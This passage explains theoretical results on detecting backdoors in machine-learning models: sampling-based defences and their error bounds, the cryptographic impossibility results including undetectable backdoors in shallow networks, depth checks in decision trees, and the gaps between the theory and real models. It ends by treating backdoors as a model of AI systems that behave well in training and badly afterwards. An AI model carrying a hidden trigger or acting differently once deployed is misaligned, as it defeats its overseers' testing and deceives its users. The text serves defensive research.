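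The defender's strategy explains why. The defender learns a new function from a small random sample of the given function's answers, uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the given function's answer, the defender flags the input. A rarer backdoor allows larger samples that still include no altered answers, which improves the predictions. The proof keeps the defender's chance of losing below about 15dε. When d = 1,000, this bound is 1.5% for a backdoor that changes one answer in a million. For a backdoor that changes one in 10,000, the bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

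Christiano and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a defender who samples functions close to the given one and checks whether they give the same answer. Functional attribution also examines models close to the given one, but it compares losses instead of answers, so their theorem doesn't cover it.

The general strategy takes exponential time, but a defender who can efficiently learn a class of functions can also efficiently defend it. If certain cryptographic tools exist, however, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. One of these tools is an obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. An efficient defender then loses about half the time, even when given the triggered input.

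*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can backdoor two kinds of shallow network so that no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly trained ones. This includes spectral methods, and it holds even when the tester has full access to the weights and training data.

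### Must a backdoor show up inside the computation?

Christiano and colleagues prove that a rare backdoor in a decision tree does leave an internal trace. A decision tree checks one bit of the input after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are random, a leaf 30 steps down receives one input in 2³⁰, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one input in a million that deep. If a backdoor changes very few answers, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. A randomly drawn trigger is unlikely to reach one in the original, so it probably reaches one in the altered tree. The defender can therefore check for a backdoor by running the tree once on the input and seeing how deep it goes.

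Logic formulas don't have the same guarantee. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which a backdoored formula differs from the normal one on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible pattern of signals at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor that checked each gate separately for rare patterns would not detect the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on almost no inputs except the trigger, so whether a backdoor is visible can depend on how the function is written.

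### Between the theorems and real models

The impossibility results for circuits and shallow networks assume a skilled attacker who constructs the model or tampers with the randomness in its training. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples can't directly choose how the trained network implements the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

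Real defenders often know more than the theorems assume. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument assumes no knowledge of what clean data looks like, but someone checking traffic signs knows that a yellow square doesn't turn a stop sign into a speed limit. Defenders may also have a clean base model or a record of the training. In Christiano and colleagues' circuit construction, one secret key from the building process would be enough to expose the trigger.

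The positive results also depend on strong assumptions. A real attacker chooses the trigger instead of drawing it at random, and may choose one that never occurs in normal inputs. The guarantee for decision trees requires evenly distributed inputs, and photographs and prompts are not evenly distributed. A defence that counts as efficient in this theory can still be far too slow for a running service.

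Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of AI systems that, without any attacker, behave well in training and badly afterwards. In that case nobody draws a random trigger, and relearning the function is a doubtful defence because a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour. They see more promise in methods that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the depth check does for decision trees, but say that examples of such methods are lacking.
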